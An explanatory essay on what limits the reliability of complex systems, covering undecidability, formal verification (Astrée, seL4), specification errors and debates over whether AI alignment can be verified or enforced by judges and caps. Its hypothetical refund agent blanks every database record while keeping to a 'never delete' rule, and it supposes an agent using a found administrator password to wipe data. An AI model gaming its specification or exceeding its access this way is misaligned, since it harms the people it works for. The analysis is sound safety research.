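# What limits the reliability of complex engineered systems, and which of those limits bind AI

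## What reliability means and how a limit can be proved

In engineering, reliability is the probability that a system does what its users require under stated conditions, over a stated period or number of demands. Engineers have made aircraft and nuclear reactors very reliable, but several fields have found limits on reliability. In the 1930s, Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing proved that no mechanical procedure can answer every question about proofs and computations. Control theory, statistics and the study of industrial accidents later added other limits. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) now cite this work to argue that nobody can make AI systems reliable. How much the work supports that conclusion depends on the result cited, because a theorem about machines with infinite memory may not apply to a real system, whereas sample size may limit what a company can know about its own product.

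### Terms, on the example of a refund agent

An airline might let an AI agent handle refunds. The agent is a language model (a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text) with access to the airline's booking and payment software. It reads a customer's message, looks up the booking, applies the fare rules and pays or declines the refund. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 26 simulated airline customer-service tasks, five times each, and used a language model to check the transcripts for rule breaches. The newest models broke the rules much less often than the older ones, but wrong charges and refunds remained the most common breach across all the models. Because the set of tasks is small and the checker can make mistakes, the ranking of breaches is more reliable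 than any exact rate.

Electropedia, the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, defines *reliability* as the probability of performing as required for a time interval under given conditions. A second Electropedia entry on *reliability* (2015) allows the interval to be measured in operating cycles or distance as well as calendar time. For the airline's refund agent, the natural unit is the request, and the probability of failure on demand is the chance that the agent gets a request wrong. If that chance is 1 in 1,000 and failures are independent, the agent handles 100 requests without a failure with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. That probability falls to about 37% for 1,000 requests and about 0.005% for 10,000, so a reliability figure means little unless the interval is stated. The conditions matter as much, because an agent that does well on simple cancellations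 may do badly in a week of storms, when the operational profile (the mix of demands a system meets in real use) shifts towards missed connections and partial refunds.

An average success rate also doesn't show whether an agent's failures are predictable. Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency by scoring each task (2p − 1)², where p is the share of repeated runs that succeed, and averaging over tasks. If one agent always handles nine kinds of request correctly and always fails on the tenth, while another fails at random on one in ten requests of every kind, both succeed 90% of the time, but the first scores 1 and the second 0.64. An airline using the first agent can send the tenth kind of request to its staff, but with the second it has to check everything. All the models that Rabanser and colleagues tested still scored low on this measure.

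To count failures, the airline needs a specification, an exact statement of what the system must and must not do. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues distinguish two ways a service can fail. It may breach its specification, as when the agent pays the same refund twice, or the specification may not correctly describe what the system was for. If the rule is "return the full price in cash" and the customer paid half the price with a voucher, an agent that follows the rule pays out money the airline never received.

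Avižienis and colleagues also distinguish an error, which is a wrong state inside the system, from a failure, which reaches the user. If the agent misreads a fare of €410 as €140, but the payment software checks the amount against the booking and rejects it, the error never reaches the customer. So even if a language model must make errors at some minimum rate, the system around it may fail less often.

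Verification means showing, by proof or exhaustive analysis, that all of a system's behaviour meets its specification, whereas testing checks only a sample of that behaviour. The airline could place a short program between the agent and the bank to block any refund larger than the sum the customer paid. A programmer can prove that no larger refund gets through, whatever text the language model produces.

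Feedback occurs when a system's output influences its later input. For example, customers may tell each other which wording won a refund, so this month's decisions change next month's messages. Emergence is behaviour of a whole system that none of its parts shows alone and that is hard to derive from them. For example, the agent might grant free cancellation whenever a fare drops after purchase, while a separate pricing program cuts fares whenever cancellations rise. One fare cut can then set off a run of cancellations and further cuts, even though both programs meet their specifications.

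### Four theorems about programs and proofs

A limit claim is a statement that some degree or kind of reliability cannot be achieved. The best-known ones rest on theorems about algorithms and formal systems.

An algorithm is a list of instructions that completes a task when a machine carries them out. To reason about all algorithms at once, Turing described an abstract machine, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* sets out in detail. It has a finite number of internal states and a tape of squares, each blank or holding one symbol. At every step, the current state and the symbol under the reading head determine what the machine writes, which way it moves along the tape and which state it enters next. For example, one such machine has two states. In state 1 it writes 0, moves right and enters state 2. In state 2 it writes 1, moves right and returns to state 1. On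 a blank tape it writes 010101… forever.

A Turing machine has unlimited tape and time, so it can do anything a real computer could do with enough memory and time. Most computer scientists accept the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that for every computable problem, some Turing machine computes the answer. If they are right, no computer will ever solve a problem that no Turing machine can solve.

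Logicians call a yes-or-no question about infinitely many cases undecidable if no single algorithm answers it correctly in every case. One example is the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. Turing's own paper dealt with closely related questions instead, such as whether a machine ever prints a given symbol.

Henry Gordon Rice generalised the result in 1951. Under Rice's theorem, any property of what a program does is undecidable if some programs have the property and others lack it. One example is "never pays out more than the customer paid". The theorem doesn't cover properties of the code's text, such as "contains the word *refund*", which can be checked with a text search.

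Gödel's incompleteness theorems are about formal systems. A formal system is a fixed set of axioms and rules for deriving statements mechanically, so that a computer can check any proposed proof line by line. It is consistent if no statement can be derived along with its negation. The first theorem, as strengthened by J. Barkley Rosser, states that any consistent formal system strong enough for a certain amount of elementary arithmetic is incomplete, meaning that some statements in its language can be neither proved nor disproved within the system. The second states that such a system, given slightly more arithmetic, cannot prove its own consistency.

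The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* explains that the first theorem concerns derivation within one particular system, so the common reading that it shows some truths to be unprovable in any system is mistaken. Some other system always proves the missing statement, if only one that includes it as an axiom. The entry acknowledges some truth in the common reading, since some arithmetical truths cannot be proved even from the standard axioms of set theory, which suffice for all ordinary mathematics. The theorems also do not apply to some useful systems. Arithmetic with addition but no multiplication is complete, and an algorithm can decide every statement in it. A fare rule that only adds and compares amounts in whole cents can be expressed in that arithmetic.

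### Five kinds of limit

Many limits have been claimed, and the claims rest on quite different kinds of support. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) lists more than forty such claims, several of them without a rigorous proof.

- A computability limit: no algorithm answers a question correctly in every case, however much time and memory it has. The halting problem is the model.
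- A complexity limit: an algorithm exists, but its cost grows so fast with the size of the problem that no real computer finishes. Proofs usually concern worst-case hardness, the cost on the most difficult instances, which may be far from the cost on those that turn up in practice.
- A statistical limit: a finite amount of data leaves some uncertainty that no analysis removes. A thousand faultless refunds hardly help to tell an agent that fails once in 10,000 requests from one that fails once in 100,000.
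- A control limit: a controller can correct a system only as fast and as finely as its measurements and actions allow. A supervisor who reviews refunds once a day cannot stop a payment that clears within the hour.
- An empirical regularity: a pattern in the systems observed so far, with no proof that the next one must follow it. Rabanser and colleagues report one, that reliability improved much less than accuracy over 24 months of model releases.

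### Six questions for a limit claim

Knowing the kind of limit does not settle whether it matters for a given system. Six questions help with that.

1. Does it deny a method for all cases, or success in one case? The halting problem rules out a universal test. Anyone can see that the two-state machine above never stops.

2. Which idealisations does it need? Common ones are unbounded memory, infinitely many inputs and zero error. A machine with finite memory and no outside input must either stop or return to an earlier state and loop, so for such a machine halting is decidable in principle, though the check may take absurdly long.

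3. Is it about the worst case or the usual one? The answer depends on the operational profile. A request that would defeat the refund agent matters little if no customer ever sends it, and a great deal if fraudsters go looking for it.

4. Does abstention, approximation or restriction of the design avoid it? Abstention means declining to answer or act instead of risking an error, as when the agent passes a doubtful claim to a colleague. The program that caps refunds at the sum paid is a restriction of the design: it makes one property provable and leaves the language model as unpredictable as before.

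5. Does it bind humans and existing dependable machines equally? Rice's theorem makes no exception for flight-control software. Rabanser and colleagues nonetheless cite a target at the US Federal Aviation Administration of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. A target is weaker evidence than a record, but an argument against reliable AI that would work just as well against reliable aircraft has gone wrong somewhere.

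6. What number does it leave for a real system? "No system is perfectly reliable" is compatible with one failure in a billion demands and with one in ten. The airline can act on the claim only when someone has worked out which of these applies to its agent.

The answers place a claim in one of four classes: proved and binding, proved but avoidable, an empirical regularity, or not established.

### A small case: no program shortens every file

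A lossless compression program, such as ZIP, encodes a file as another, ideally shorter, file from which a matching program can restore the original exactly. A simple counting argument proves that no such program can shorten every file.

No program can shorten every n-bit file in a way that lets each one be restored exactly. A file is a string of bits, and there are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but only 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻¹ = 2ⁿ − 1 shorter strings, including the empty one. If a program shortened every n-bit file, at least two files would have the same output, and a restoring program could return only one of them from it. With n = 3, eight files would have to share seven strings: the empty one, 0, 1, 00, 01, 10 and 11.

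The same count shows that large savings are rare. Only 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ⁺¹ − 1 strings are at least k bits shorter than n, so fewer than one n-bit file in 2ᵏ⁻¹ can shrink by k bits or more. Fewer than one file in 128 can shrink by one byte (8 bits) or more, and fewer than one in 6 × 10²³ can shrink by ten bytes or more.

A lossless compression program that shortens at least one file must lengthen another. Suppose it lengthened none. Let M be the length in bits of the shortest file it shortens, and let N be the length of that file's output, so N is less than M. The program shortens no N-bit file, because N is less than M, and by assumption it lengthens none either. All 2ᴺ files of N bits therefore have N-bit outputs. The M-bit file also has an N-bit output, and since the program is lossless, all these outputs must be different. That would require 2ᴺ + 1 different N-bit strings, but only 2ᴺ exist.

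Compression can still work well on particular kinds of file. Suppose the refund agent keeps a log of 1,000 decisions, each recorded as "approved" or "declined", with no spaces. At eight letters a word and eight bits a letter, the log takes 64,000 bits. A compression program can write a 1 as a marker and then one bit for each decision, which shrinks the log almost 64-fold, to 1,001 bits. For any other file, the program writes a 0 and then copies the file unchanged, which makes it one bit longer.

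The theorem rules out a method that shrinks every file, but it doesn't settle whether a particular file will shrink. Unlike the undecidability of the halting problem, it doesn't depend on unbounded memory or infinitely many inputs, since it holds even for the eight three-bit files. It does require that every original be recovered exactly. It also gives every file equal weight, although nearly all possible files are patternless strings that nobody stores. Of the 2⁶⁴⁰⁰⁰ files with 64,000 bits, only 2¹⁰⁰⁰ are logs of the kind just described.

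Programmers get around the theorem in each of the ways listed under the fourth question. A compressor abstains when it copies a file unchanged behind a marker. JPEG photographs only approximate the original picture, and some audio formats restrict the design by accepting only sound. The theorem also applies to people, so a clerk who invents a shorthand cannot shorten every possible message either. The limit is proved but avoidable, and the remaining overhead is small. Deflate, the method inside ZIP, need add at most 5 bytes for every 65,535 bytes of input, or about 0.008%.

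## Proving that a program will behave

The short program that caps the airline's refunds is easy to verify because a programmer wrote it to be verifiable. A company that buys or trains its software would prefer a general checker that takes any program and reports whether it will behave as intended. Turing's and Rice's theorems show that no such checker can exist.

### Why no checker covers every program

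Suppose a programmer claims to have written a halting checker, H. Given the text of any program and an input, H always finishes and correctly outputs "stops" or "runs forever". This claim leads to a contradiction in three steps.

1. The text of a program is a string of symbols, so a program can receive it as input. A program can even receive its own text, as when a word counter counts the words in its own code.
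2. The programmer uses H to write another program, D. Given the text of a program P, D runs H to find out what P does with its own text as input. If H outputs "stops", D goes into an endless loop. If H outputs "runs forever", D stops.
3. The programmer runs D on D's own text. If H outputs "stops" for this case, D loops forever. If H outputs "runs forever", D stops.

H is wrong either way, so it cannot exist. Logicians call this a diagonal argument, because it can be pictured as a table with a row for every program and a column for every program's text. Each program meets its own text on the table's diagonal. D does the opposite of each program there, so it differs from every row, even though the table lists every program. Fixing H to handle D doesn't help, because one can build a new D from the fixed checker.

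The proof rules out an algorithm that always stops, never errs and covers every program. Dropping any one of these conditions removes the contradiction. If H may run forever on hard cases, D may never get an output from it. If H may err, it can be wrong about D without contradiction. If H covers only programs of a certain kind, D may not be of that kind.

Rice's theorem follows by a reduction, which means showing that a solution to one problem would also solve another. Suppose a checker could tell, for any program, whether it ever pays a customer more than the customer paid. For any program P and input x, we can write a program Q that runs P on x with no connection to the bank and then, if P stops, refunds a customer €1 million for a €100 ticket. Q overpays exactly when P stops on x, so applying the checker to Q would solve the halting problem.

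The argument about overpayment extends to any other behaviour. Suppose some program G has a given property of what programs compute, and a program that never outputs anything lacks it. Let Q be a program that, on input y, first runs P on x and then runs G on y. If P stops, Q computes exactly what G computes, so it has the property. If P runs forever, Q never outputs anything, so it lacks the property. A checker for the property would again decide whether P stops. (If a program without output has the property, the same argument works with a G that lacks it.) Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues used the same reduction in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016) to prove that no algorithm can decide for every program and input whether running the program will harm humans.

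People can still settle particular cases, even a great many of them. In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó defined S(n) as the largest number of steps that a Turing machine with n states and two symbols can take on a blank tape before it stops. No algorithm computes S(n) for every n, because it could be used to decide whether any such machine halts on a blank tape, by running the machine for S(n) steps and checking whether it had stopped. But *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) proves that S(5) is 47,176,870, so a five-state machine that starts on a blank tape and is still running after that many steps will never stop. The proof determines whether each of 181,385,789 five-state machines stops, and all of it was checked with Coq, a program that verifies mathematical proofs line by line.

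### What engineers do instead

A checker is sound if every program it passes has the required property, and complete if it passes every program that has it. By Rice's theorem, no checker for arbitrary programs is sound, complete and certain to finish. Giving up the certainty of finishing makes a sound and complete checker possible for only some properties. For example, an engineer can confirm that a program stops by running it and waiting. But no procedure, however long it runs, passes exactly the programs that never overpay. If one did, an engineer could use it to find out whether any program P stops, which is impossible in general. The engineer would write a program Q that runs P and overpays only if P stops, then run the procedure on Q while running P alongside. Either P would stop, or the procedure would pass Q, which would show that P never stops. Engineers who need a guarantee therefore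 keep soundness and accept some other limitation.

Trying to prove that a program has no errors can produce false alarms. Astrée, a tool from the École Normale Supérieure in Paris, looks for run-time errors in C programs, such as dividing by zero or reading past the end of a list. It computes a simplified description that includes everything the program could do, and perhaps some things it could not. If the description contains no error, neither does the program. Otherwise, Astrée raises an alarm, which may be false. *The Astrée Static Analyzer*, published by the school, includes a small example in which a program sets B to true when X is zero, and divides 1 by X only when B is false. The division is safe, but an analyser that tracked each variable separately would lose the link between B and X and raise an alarm. Astrée tracks the link, so it doesn't raise one.

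People have to examine each false alarm. General-purpose analysers typically raise false alarms on 10% to 20% of a program's basic operations, according to École Normale Supérieure, and even a rate of 1% leaves 1,000 in a program with 100,000 operations. In November 2003, Astrée proved the absence of run-time errors in the primary flight-control software of the Airbus A340, which has 132,000 lines of C. The analysis took 80 minutes on a desktop computer and raised no false alarms.

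Astrée's developers achieved this by limiting it to programs in which no function calls itself and no memory is requested during the run, and by building in knowledge of the mathematics of control software. *Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software*, by the Airbus engineers Souyris and Delmas, explains that even on these programs the tool at first raises a small number of false alarms, which its users must bring down to zero. Other software is harder to analyse. *INS*, from the French national research agency (ANR), describes AstréeA, a version for avionics programs whose tasks run side by side. After four years of work, AstréeA could analyse all 1.6 million lines of an Airbus example, but it raised many alarms.

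Another option is to let the checker output "don't know". *Turing machines deciders, part I* (Blanchard, Deka and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team behind the S(5) proof did this. They wrote programs that output HALT, NONHALT or UNKNOWN, each specialised in one way of running forever. For example, it's easy to write one that detects the machine from the previous section that writes 010101… without end, because that machine repeats the same moves two squares further along. The difficulty is deciding the machines that remain unknown. Each group that the existing programs couldn't decide needed a new idea, and the project took two years, until July 2024.

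Engineers can also restrict the programming language so that every program stops, for instance by requiring the number of repetitions of each loop to be set before the loop starts. *Making the Software TCB Trustworthy* (2019) presents one such language, Cogent, in which researchers have written several file systems, the software that organises data on a disk. The restriction makes some useful programs impossible to write, including an interpreter for all programs in the language. If the language could express that interpreter, it could also express a program that takes the text of any program, runs that program on that text and adds 1 to the result. Given its own text, this new program would have to output a number one greater than its own output, which is impossible.

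Even when a program is guaranteed to stop, whether it behaves correctly can be undecidable. Consider a program that takes a number n, runs P for n steps, and overpays if P has stopped by then. It finishes for every n, but it overpays for some n exactly when P eventually stops. Whether it ever overpays is therefore undecidable if n can be any number.

The most demanding choice is to write the program together with its proof. One example is seL4, a kernel, which is the core of an operating system and controls every other program's access to memory and hardware. It comes with a machine-checked proof that its C code does what its specification requires and that every call to the kernel finishes. Trustworthy Systems, the research group that developed seL4, reports that the original version had 8,700 lines of C and that a 200,000-line proof covered 7,500 of them, or about 27 lines of proof for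 each verified line. The whole project took about 25 person-years, including new research and tools. Proving the C code exposed 144 defects, after earlier use had exposed 16. *Making the Software TCB Trustworthy* puts the kernel's lifetime cost at $400 a line, compared with $100 for L4 Pistachio, a related kernel without such a proof, and $1,000 for Green Hills Integrity, a commercial kernel.

The original proof assumed that the compiler, which translates C into machine instructions, made no mistakes. The group has since removed this assumption for two processor families, according to Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project*. A verified compiler such as CompCert is a more general solution. CompCert translates a large subset of C for four processor families, and its developers proved in Coq that the output does the same as the source program. That took roughly 100,000 lines of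 Coq and six person-years. Its documentation, CompCert (2025), covers version 3.16, so development continues.

Undecidability did not stop either project, because people found the arguments and a computer only had to check them, which always finishes. But the proofs have to be updated as the code changes, and *The seL4 Verification Journey* (Andronick, 2022) reports that seL4 had more than a million lines of proof by 2022. Heiser (2026), who works on seL4, calls its verification "still unrivalled" and notes that safety-critical systems now use it. Whether a specification describes the right behavior is a separate problem, which the next section covers.

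### Finite memory

Halting is decidable in principle for a computer with finite memory and no outside input. With M bits of memory, the computer has 2ᴹ possible states, so a program that runs for more than 2ᴹ steps must have repeated a state and will loop forever. An engineer could therefore decide halting by running the program for that long. The diagonal argument doesn't rule this out, because the checker needs memory to simulate the program and more to count the steps. Any D built from the checker would therefore need more than M bits, and the checker only covers programs that fit in M bits.

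A program with M bits of memory has 2ᴹ possible states, too many to step through unless M is small. A supercomputer that ran 10¹⁸ steps a second would need two weeks to go through them all for 80 bits and about 40,000 years for 100 bits, and a single kilobyte has about 8,000 bits. Engineers therefore treat a finite machine much as they would an infinite one and look for an argument that covers all its runs at once. Astrée took 80 minutes to build such an argument for the A340 code, whose states no computer could have listed.

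### The case that alignment is unverifiable

*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, 2026) uses the theorems of Gödel and Turing to argue that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave in undecidable and unpredictable ways. An AI system is aligned, in the sense used here, if its behaviour stays within what people intend. *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (Dougherty, 2026) proposes teaching students that, by Rice's theorem, guarantees of "aligned" behaviour can never be total. This is true for a tool that must accept arbitrary programs, but a proof about one program, such as the proof of seL4, can be total within its assumptions.

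The most detailed version is a June 2026 preprint by Gumbau Mezquita, *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. He treats a general AI as a system that can carry out any computation and rewrite itself without limit. He argues that no algorithm can certify the safety of such systems infallibly, completely and with a reasonable amount of computation. His argument relies on Rice's theorem for the case where inputs are unlimited.

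For finite worlds, he uses a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. It states that no algorithm can decide, for every sentence of first-order logic, whether that sentence is true in all finite structures. A finite structure is a finite collection of objects with relations between them, such as a database of bookings and refunds. "Every refund belongs to some booking" is a first-order sentence about such a database.

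The proof again starts from the halting problem. For any Turing machine, one can write a sentence that describes a complete record of a halting run. The record is a finite grid of moments and tape squares, with the input in the first row, each later row following from the one before by the machine's rules, and a halting state at the end. A finite structure fits this description exactly when the machine halts, so the sentence's negation is true in all finite structures exactly when the machine runs forever. An algorithm that recognised the sentences true in all finite structures would therefore solve the halting problem.

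Gumbau Mezquita reads the finite structures as possible configurations of hardware and surroundings. He accepts that an exhaustive search can certify any single configuration, though the search may be impractical, and concludes that nobody can certify them all. The airline, however, wants to know only about its own agent on its own servers. He answers that a system that rewrites itself may behave differently tomorrow, so certifying today's version is not enough. He applies Rice's theorem to the property "stays safe after the next change" and shows that, under certain conditions, no algorithm can predict for every system whether a change will preserve safety. He infers that only a system that has stopped changing what it computes can be given a lasting certificate.

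The inference fails because a result about all self-modifying systems does not determine what someone can prove about a particular one. Suppose the refund agent rewrites itself every night to handle one more kind of request, but cannot alter the program that caps refunds. Its behaviour keeps changing, but the proof about the cap still covers every future version. Gumbau Mezquita acknowledges that restricting the permitted changes can avoid his theorem. The drawback he names is lost freedom to self-improve, which is small when the restriction protects only the cap.

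He also argues that supervision by other AI systems cannot close the gap, because a supervisor able to understand a general AI would itself be a general AI and need its own supervisor. This argument has the same weakness. The program that caps refunds is far simpler than the agent it constrains, and it can block a payment without understanding the agent.

Another of his theorems concerns checkers that look at a system's behaviour on a finite set of inputs. For every such checker that approves systems with faultless test results, he constructs a series of systems that behave correctly on the inputs it inspects and wrongly elsewhere. This is a sound objection to relying on tests alone. He extends it to every checker that finishes in finite time, arguing that none can inspect infinitely many cases. The extension is wrong because a checker can reason from the program's code instead of inspecting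 each case. If a program refunds the smaller of the amount requested and the amount the customer paid, anyone who reads that line can tell that it never refunds too much, whatever customers request.

### The reply that developers choose what to build

Melo, Máximo and colleagues accept in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (*Scientific Reports*, 2025) that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI system is aligned. They stress that this result concerns arbitrary systems. Developers can instead start with components that provably have a property and combine them only by operations that provably preserve it. Every system built this way has the property, and there are infinitely many such systems.

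Their main example is a filter in which a second program, called a judge, examines each output of the AI model. If the judge rejects an output, the system returns a harmless standard answer. If the model and the judge always finish, every output that leaves the system satisfies the judge, whatever the model does. The airline's cap on refunds works the same way. But the guarantee covers only what the judge checks. A judge that compares each refund with the price of the ticket will pass two refunds of €80 each on a ticket that cost €100, so it has to keep a running total for the booking.

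Melo and colleagues also claim that a guarantee of halting makes an AI system's other properties decidable. Halting alone is not enough, as the program that takes any number n showed. The length of the input must also be limited, so that the number of cases is finite. They assume such a limit when they discuss neural networks, and add that deciding whether a system is aligned does not come close to making it aligned.

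Gumbau Mezquita replies that restricting AI to finite machines that halt only moves the difficulty, because a guarantee across all finite configurations remains out of reach. That is true, but the proposal was to build particular machines, which doesn't require checking every possible one.

### What a fixed network with tools comes to

Current AI systems don't exactly fit either side's picture. A trained language model is a fixed list of numbers and a fixed series of arithmetic operations on them. Melo and colleagues note that such a network always finishes running, and that with inputs of L bits there are only 2ᴸ cases to check. Rice's theorem therefore doesn't apply to a single pass through the network, but there are far too many cases to check one by one. A model that reads 200,000 tokens (fragments of words) from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10^1,000,000 possible full-length inputs. There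 are better methods than trying every input, and the section on computing budgets covers how much computation they need.

A program with a loop may never halt. A model writes one token at a time until it produces a token that marks the end, but nothing in the network guarantees that it will produce one, so operators set a maximum length. An agent adds an outer loop, where software calls the model again with the results of its last action. Melo and colleagues recommend a counter that also ends this loop after a fixed number of rounds. For example, a refund agent always stops if it is limited to 50 rounds and every tool it uses has a time limit.

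If the agent can write and run code, Rice's theorem again limits any checker that must approve all such code in advance. The airline can avoid this by running the code in isolation, with limits on time and memory, and checking the result before anything reaches the bank. Whether a program stops within 60 seconds is decidable, because the airline can run it for that long and see.

Stored notes matter more, because an agent that restarts every morning but keeps its files combines a fixed controller with a store that can keep growing. Turing's machine has the same form, with a fixed table of states and an endless tape. A time limit on each session does not limit the whole series, so these agents are the closest that current systems come to having unbounded memory. The airline can restore the bound by limiting both the store and the number of sessions, or it can prove a property that holds whatever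 the notes contain, as it does with the cap.

The other premise, that the checker must handle an arbitrary program, does not hold for the airline, which has one agent to check. But the reply that developers choose what to build fits seL4 better than a language model. seL4's engineers chose every line and rewrote code that hindered a proof. A language model's developers choose its architecture and training data, then accept whatever program the training produces. That program's additions and multiplications provably finish, but nobody has proved that any one of them makes the model honest or careful, or knows how such a property would survive when they are combined.

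The proof that no universal checker can exist applies to AI as it does to all other software. Developers can still avoid this limit for a particular AI system, at least for properties that a small verified program can enforce from outside. Nobody has established the stronger claim that a general AI can never be certified as safe. Developers have no proof that a large language model behaves well in general. This is because they lack an exact statement of good behaviour and a practical way to prove that a network that size satisfies it, not because of undecidability.

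## Writing a specification that matches the need

A proof shows that a program meets its specification, provided that the proof's assumptions about the world are true. The airline's refund cap could have a flawless proof and still lose the airline money. Four conditions must be met for a proved program to be reliable in use.

1. The requirement is right. If the airline asks only that no refund exceed the sum paid, a program that refuses every refund meets the requirement.
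2. The formal statement means the same as the requirement. Suppose it compares two numbers and ignores currencies. A customer who paid ¥14,000, roughly €80, could then receive €14,000.
3. The checker accepts only valid proofs. A bug in it could let a faulty cap through.
4. The hardware and surroundings behave as assumed. If the bank's software repeats a payment after a lost connection, the customer gets two refunds although the program approved one.

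### An agent that never deletes anything

Suppose the airline also lets its agent tidy the customer database, under the rule "never delete customer data". An engineer has to make this exact. The database consists of numbered records, so let Kₜ be the set of record numbers in it after t operations. The engineer writes:

Kₜ ⊆ Kₜ₊₁ for every t

No record number ever disappears. The agent can only add a record or change a record's contents, and neither operation removes a number, so the proof takes two lines.

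The airline then asks the agent to cut storage costs. The database holds a million records of 2,000 bytes each. The agent replaces the contents of each record with a single blank character, which shrinks the data from 2 gigabytes to 1 megabyte. The airline has lost its customer data, but the agent has kept to its specification because every record number is still there.

The engineer could forbid changes to contents as well, but then nobody could correct a misspelt name. It would be better to keep old versions by requiring that Lₜ, the log of everything written in the first t operations, always be an initial part of Lₜ₊₁. The agent can still add a blank version of a record, but the earlier version stays in the log.

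This specification has gaps too. A customer may ask the airline to erase her data, so the rule needs an exception for valid requests. Whether a request is valid depends on who sent it, which can't be determined from the database alone. The agent may also fill the disk with useless versions. The proof assumes that the agent reaches the disk only through its two operations, so an agent that finds an administrator's password can wipe everything.

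Engineers can find such gaps, which rechecking the proof would not reveal, by testing the specification itself. For instance, they can try to derive from it something they want, such as "Staff can still read in June the address that a customer gave in March." This does not follow from the first version, and anyone who tried to prove it would soon notice that the address could be overwritten.

### Errors that proofs have missed

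Specialists make these mistakes too. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues studied three verified distributed systems, in which several computers keep consistent copies of data, and found more than a dozen bugs. *Specifying Paxos for System Builders* (2026) points out that these bugs were in the formal specifications and proofs, not in the original protocols the systems were based on. Verification does remove errors, as it did in seL4, but the remaining errors tend to be in parts the proof does not cover.

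An error in a formal statement can be hard to see. The Flyspeck project produced a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which is about the densest way to pack equal spheres. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, recount a flaw that a reader found in how the result was stated. The result bounds the density of a packing inside a ball of radius r by π/√18 + c/r, where π/√18 is about 0.74. The intended claim has one constant c for all packings, but the stated one lets c depend on the packing. The two claims differ only in the order of "there is a constant" and "for every packing". If c = 5 for all packings, none has a density more than 0.005 above π/√18 at r = 1,000. If some packing has c = 5,000, its bound at that radius is above 5, which is useless because no density exceeds 1.

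### Whether trust in a proof needs readers

In 1979 the computer scientists Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that verification could never give programs the certainty of mathematics. According to Kallel and El Louadi, the three held that a theorem becomes reliable because many people read, doubt, simplify, teach and reuse it, and that proofs about programs cannot be trusted in the same way because they are long, mechanical and unreadable, and so never go through this process.

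A machine can check that each step of a proof follows, and can repeat the check whenever anyone asks, so nobody has to read the whole seL4 proof. People do have to read the specification, the list of assumptions and the checker, and the 1979 argument still applies to these.

The philosopher James Fetzer made a different objection in 1988. He argued that a program runs on a physical machine, and a proof, which only relates formal objects to each other, cannot establish that the machine matches its formal description. This is correct, but it applies equally to the calculation that a bridge will bear its load. Engineers deal with it by writing down their assumptions and testing or removing them, as the seL4 group did with its assumption that the compiler was correct.

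Kallel and El Louadi extend Fetzer's argument to specifications. To check mechanically that a formal statement S captures an informal question Q, one needs a formal version of Q, S′. Someone then has to check that S′ captures Q, and so on until a person simply judges that it does. The argument is sound and applies to every engineer who works from somebody's wishes, but it doesn't show how likely that judgment is to be wrong. A person will misjudge a one-line rule about refunds far less often than thousands of lines of definitions.

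### The 722 manuscripts

The debate got a large test on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI published 722 AI-written mathematical manuscripts. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) describes them as organised into 372 families of problems. Some came with code in Lean, a language for formal proofs. A small program called the kernel checks every step of a Lean proof.

DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, answered with an attack on three points: specification, regress and utility.

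A machine can produce a flawless proof of the wrong statement, and the right statement can be hard to find. According to Euler's formula, counting the corners of a solid with flat faces, subtracting the number of edges and adding the number of faces gives 2. But a solid shaped like a picture frame gives 0, and mathematicians took about a century to define which solids the formula covers.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, shows how small an error in a formal statement can be. It gives a formal version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean would reject any proof of it, but could accept a proof of a misstatement that happened to be true.

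According to Xena, about 45% of the 722 papers came with some Lean code. (DeMillo and Lipton give a lower count of 162 machine-verified papers, which they attribute to OpenAI.) Of the 290 theorems with code, around 38 have code that does not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. By 12 November OpenAI had retracted three papers because of a sign error. None of the three had Lean code, but neither did more than half of all the papers, so this is weak evidence that the code keeps errors out.

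For many of the other papers, nobody had yet systematically compared the statements, compiled the code and checked the proofs, although Xena expected no failures. The release is therefore still a set of claims, some much better supported than others.

Companies can make it easier or harder to check that formal statements match the intended claims. In August 2026 OpenAI released ten results with Lean proofs, and Kallel and El Louadi measured the files. The proofs, which Lean checks, took up 379 times as much space as the statements, so people had little to read. But the statements introduced 218 new definitions where they could have used ones from Mathlib, Lean's shared library, that many people had already examined. Four weeks later, mathematicians still disagreed about whether one of the results was a counterexample to a conjecture by Alain Connes, as claimed.

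### A checked proof that differs from the written one

Even when the theorem is stated correctly, its formal proof may not follow the written argument. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give an example from school algebra in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They asked an OpenAI model to put into Lean a bad proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1. The proof used the wrong factorisation, (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the polynomial equals 1. The model returned a valid proof using the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted it even though the written argument was wrong.

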